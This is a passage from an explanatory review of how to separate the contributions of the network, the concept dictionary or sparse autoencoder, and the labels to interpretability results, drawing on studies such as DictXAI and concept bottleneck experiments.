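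Real systems show interactions of this kind. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied software agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They tested all 16 ways of assigning either a weak or a stronger language model to the four modules. With the weak model in every module, the agent solved 21.6 per cent of algebra problems. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone lowered this to 18.4 per cent, but using it for both planning and action raised it to 63.2 per cent. Over algebra and geometry together, planning still had a small positive Shapley value.

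The shares also depend on which weak model is used as the starting point. Yang and colleagues repeated a robot-control task with a different weak model and ranked the stronger models by how much their reasoning modules contributed. 92 per cent of pairs kept their order. When the models were ranked by their reflection modules, only 58 per cent did, which is not much better than chance.

An older study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), found that the gains from repairing a system's components separately added up to nearly the gain from repairing them all together. The researchers paid people to correct the output of the three components of an image-captioning system. Before any corrections, 57.8 per cent of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the component that detects words for the image raised this to 68.0 per cent, correcting the one that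 writes sentences raised it to 59.3, and correcting the one that ranks them raised it to 73.6. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9 per cent. The separate gains sum to 27.5 percentage points, compared with a joint gain of 29.1.

This average hid interactions on individual images. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the sentence writer assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. So even if the average interaction over many latents is small, the faults of a particular latent may not be independent.

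In the robot experiments, correcting all the uncertain concepts of a standard network that had learned the right concepts from correct labels raised its accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent. But the same kind of correction lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent in a version that had learned from machine-made labels. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the networks' concept probabilities with the yes-or-no answers those probabilities implied. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though this corrected nothing. The networks had been relying on extra information in the exact probabilities, which any correction erased.

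### Why the network is the hardest stage to replace

A researcher can relabel a latent without changing the SAE or the network. Replacing the SAE requires new labels but leaves the network unchanged. Replacing the network changes all three stages, because a direction learned on the old network has no meaning in the new network's activations, which may have a different number of dimensions. The SAE must be retrained and its latents relabelled. Some of the difference between the explanations of the old and new networks will then be due to the SAE's random seed.

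The opposite error is also possible, because two networks can differ while their dictionaries look the same. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compared two training stages of a small network that recognised the digits 3, 5 and 8, with 94 per cent accuracy at the earlier stage and 98 per cent at the later one. They learned a separate dictionary for each stage with an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation, and looked at the images that activated each concept most. The two sets of images were practically indistinguishable, and SAEs did not reveal the difference either. With the older method, the difference lay in weaker activations on ambiguous digits, which do not appear among the strongest examples.

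Their alternative needs no dictionary. It ranks how close every pair of images is in each network and looks for groups that are close together in one but far apart in the other. This could show that one network groups citations with hockey scores and another does not. However, it compares only two networks at a time, and someone still has to name the groups of examples it finds. Kondapaneni and colleagues also mention "universal" SAEs, which learn one dictionary for several networks but must be retrained for each new network.

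These dependencies also complicate the averaging over orders. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), a paper on pricing the data used to build AI models, objects that such averages can include situations that never arise in a real pipeline. One example here is a new network combined with directions learned on the old one. A crossed design therefore has to keep the dictionary's *recipe* fixed, including its training text, size and method, and refit the directions for each network. A supervised dictionary makes this easier because the list of concepts and the labelled passages can stay the same.

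### DictXAI: concepts defined in the input

A method from October 2026 avoids refitting altogether. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define concepts as patterns in the input instead of directions in the activations. Their method, DictXAI, writes an input *x* as a sum of a few patterns $d_j$ from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder $d_0$:

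$$x = d_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

It chooses the strengths $\alpha_j$ to keep both the remainder and the total strength small. Since the sum equals *x* exactly, the network's output *f*(*x*) does not change. The method then divides the credit for this output among the patterns. The simplest way to do so is to remove one pattern and record how much the output falls:

$$R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$$

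The strengths do not depend on the network, so two networks that receive the same input get the same description of it, and any difference in $R_j$ comes from the networks. If the patterns have definitions, such as a wave of a certain width, their labels stay fixed too. The dictionary can still be incomplete. Some ways of dividing the credit make the shares of the patterns and the remainder add up to the output. A large share for the remainder would then suggest that the dictionary lacks something the network uses.

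In one test, Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6, which let a network recognise sixes from the watermark alone. They removed the patterns whose contributions overlapped most with the watermark and retrained the network. At the best setting, its accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean images, for each of three types of watermark. The researchers gave the method the watermark's location, so the test measured how cleanly the method could remove a known fault and did not show whether it could discover one.

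They also used a dictionary of 300,000 defined waveforms to examine a network that classified heartbeats as narrow or wide. The explanation suggested that the network mainly detected wide beats and output "narrow" when it found none. If so, noise that obscured the beats should shift its outputs towards "narrow", and moderate noise did.

DictXAI needs inputs of a fixed size, so it cannot currently handle raw text or images that vary in size. This rules out "legal citation" and every other concept in ordinary text. DictXAI also suits concepts that can be added to an input, such as a stripe or a waveform, better than relations between parts. A fork in chess, for example, can involve many different pieces and squares, and would need a separate pattern for each arrangement. Schnake and colleagues warn that the number of patterns needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. A dictionary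 of measured examples, such as the spectra of known microbes, cannot represent a microbe missing from the collection.

The method also serves a different purpose from an SAE. It shows which input patterns affect the output, but not whether the network has an internal unit for them, so it cannot explain why a particular latent is unreadable. Its use across architectures has been argued for but not yet been demonstrated. The main experiments used five copies of one small image network, a single heartbeat network, and two ways of processing microbe spectra, but did not compare architectures.

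### No published study crosses all three stages

No published study appears to vary the network, the dictionary and the label in one design for SAE latents. Van der Ben and colleagues come closest, but each of their experiments changed only one factor. They analysed their two networks separately, and their statistical model has no interaction terms, so it could not have detected an interaction like the 0.18 in the invented example.

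Skirzyński and colleagues did cross three factors, but for concept bottleneck networks. They combined four architectures with five sets of concepts and three sources of corrections. Without corrections, replacing an incomplete list of concepts with the right one raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in one architecture, 6.9 in another and 0.7 in a third. In the fourth, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. A study of one architecture would have given a misleading estimate of how much the concept list matters.

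Even this design never tests the machine-made labels with the right list of concepts, only with incomplete or machine-chosen ones, so we cannot tell from the results how much the harm from bad labels depends on the list. The standard network also used a different training method with the machine-made labels, so any difference in its results may be partly due to the training method.

*SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of alignment benchmarks, offers a template for the analysis. It treats the model, prompt wording and other variables as factors, and calculates what share of the variation in scores each factor and interaction explains. Applied to the four invented accuracies, this method would attribute about 69 per cent of the variation to the dictionary, 19 per cent to the label and 13 per cent to their interaction. The interaction's share looks small, although more than half of the joint gain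 of 0.32 came from the interaction, so a study of this kind should also report the accuracy of every combination.

For the citation latent, a full design could use the original network and one trained on many more court opinions. Each network would have an SAE and a supervised dictionary, and an automatic explainer and a trusted reader would each label both, giving eight combinations. Training perhaps five SAEs with different seeds on each network would show whether results differ more between networks than between seeds.
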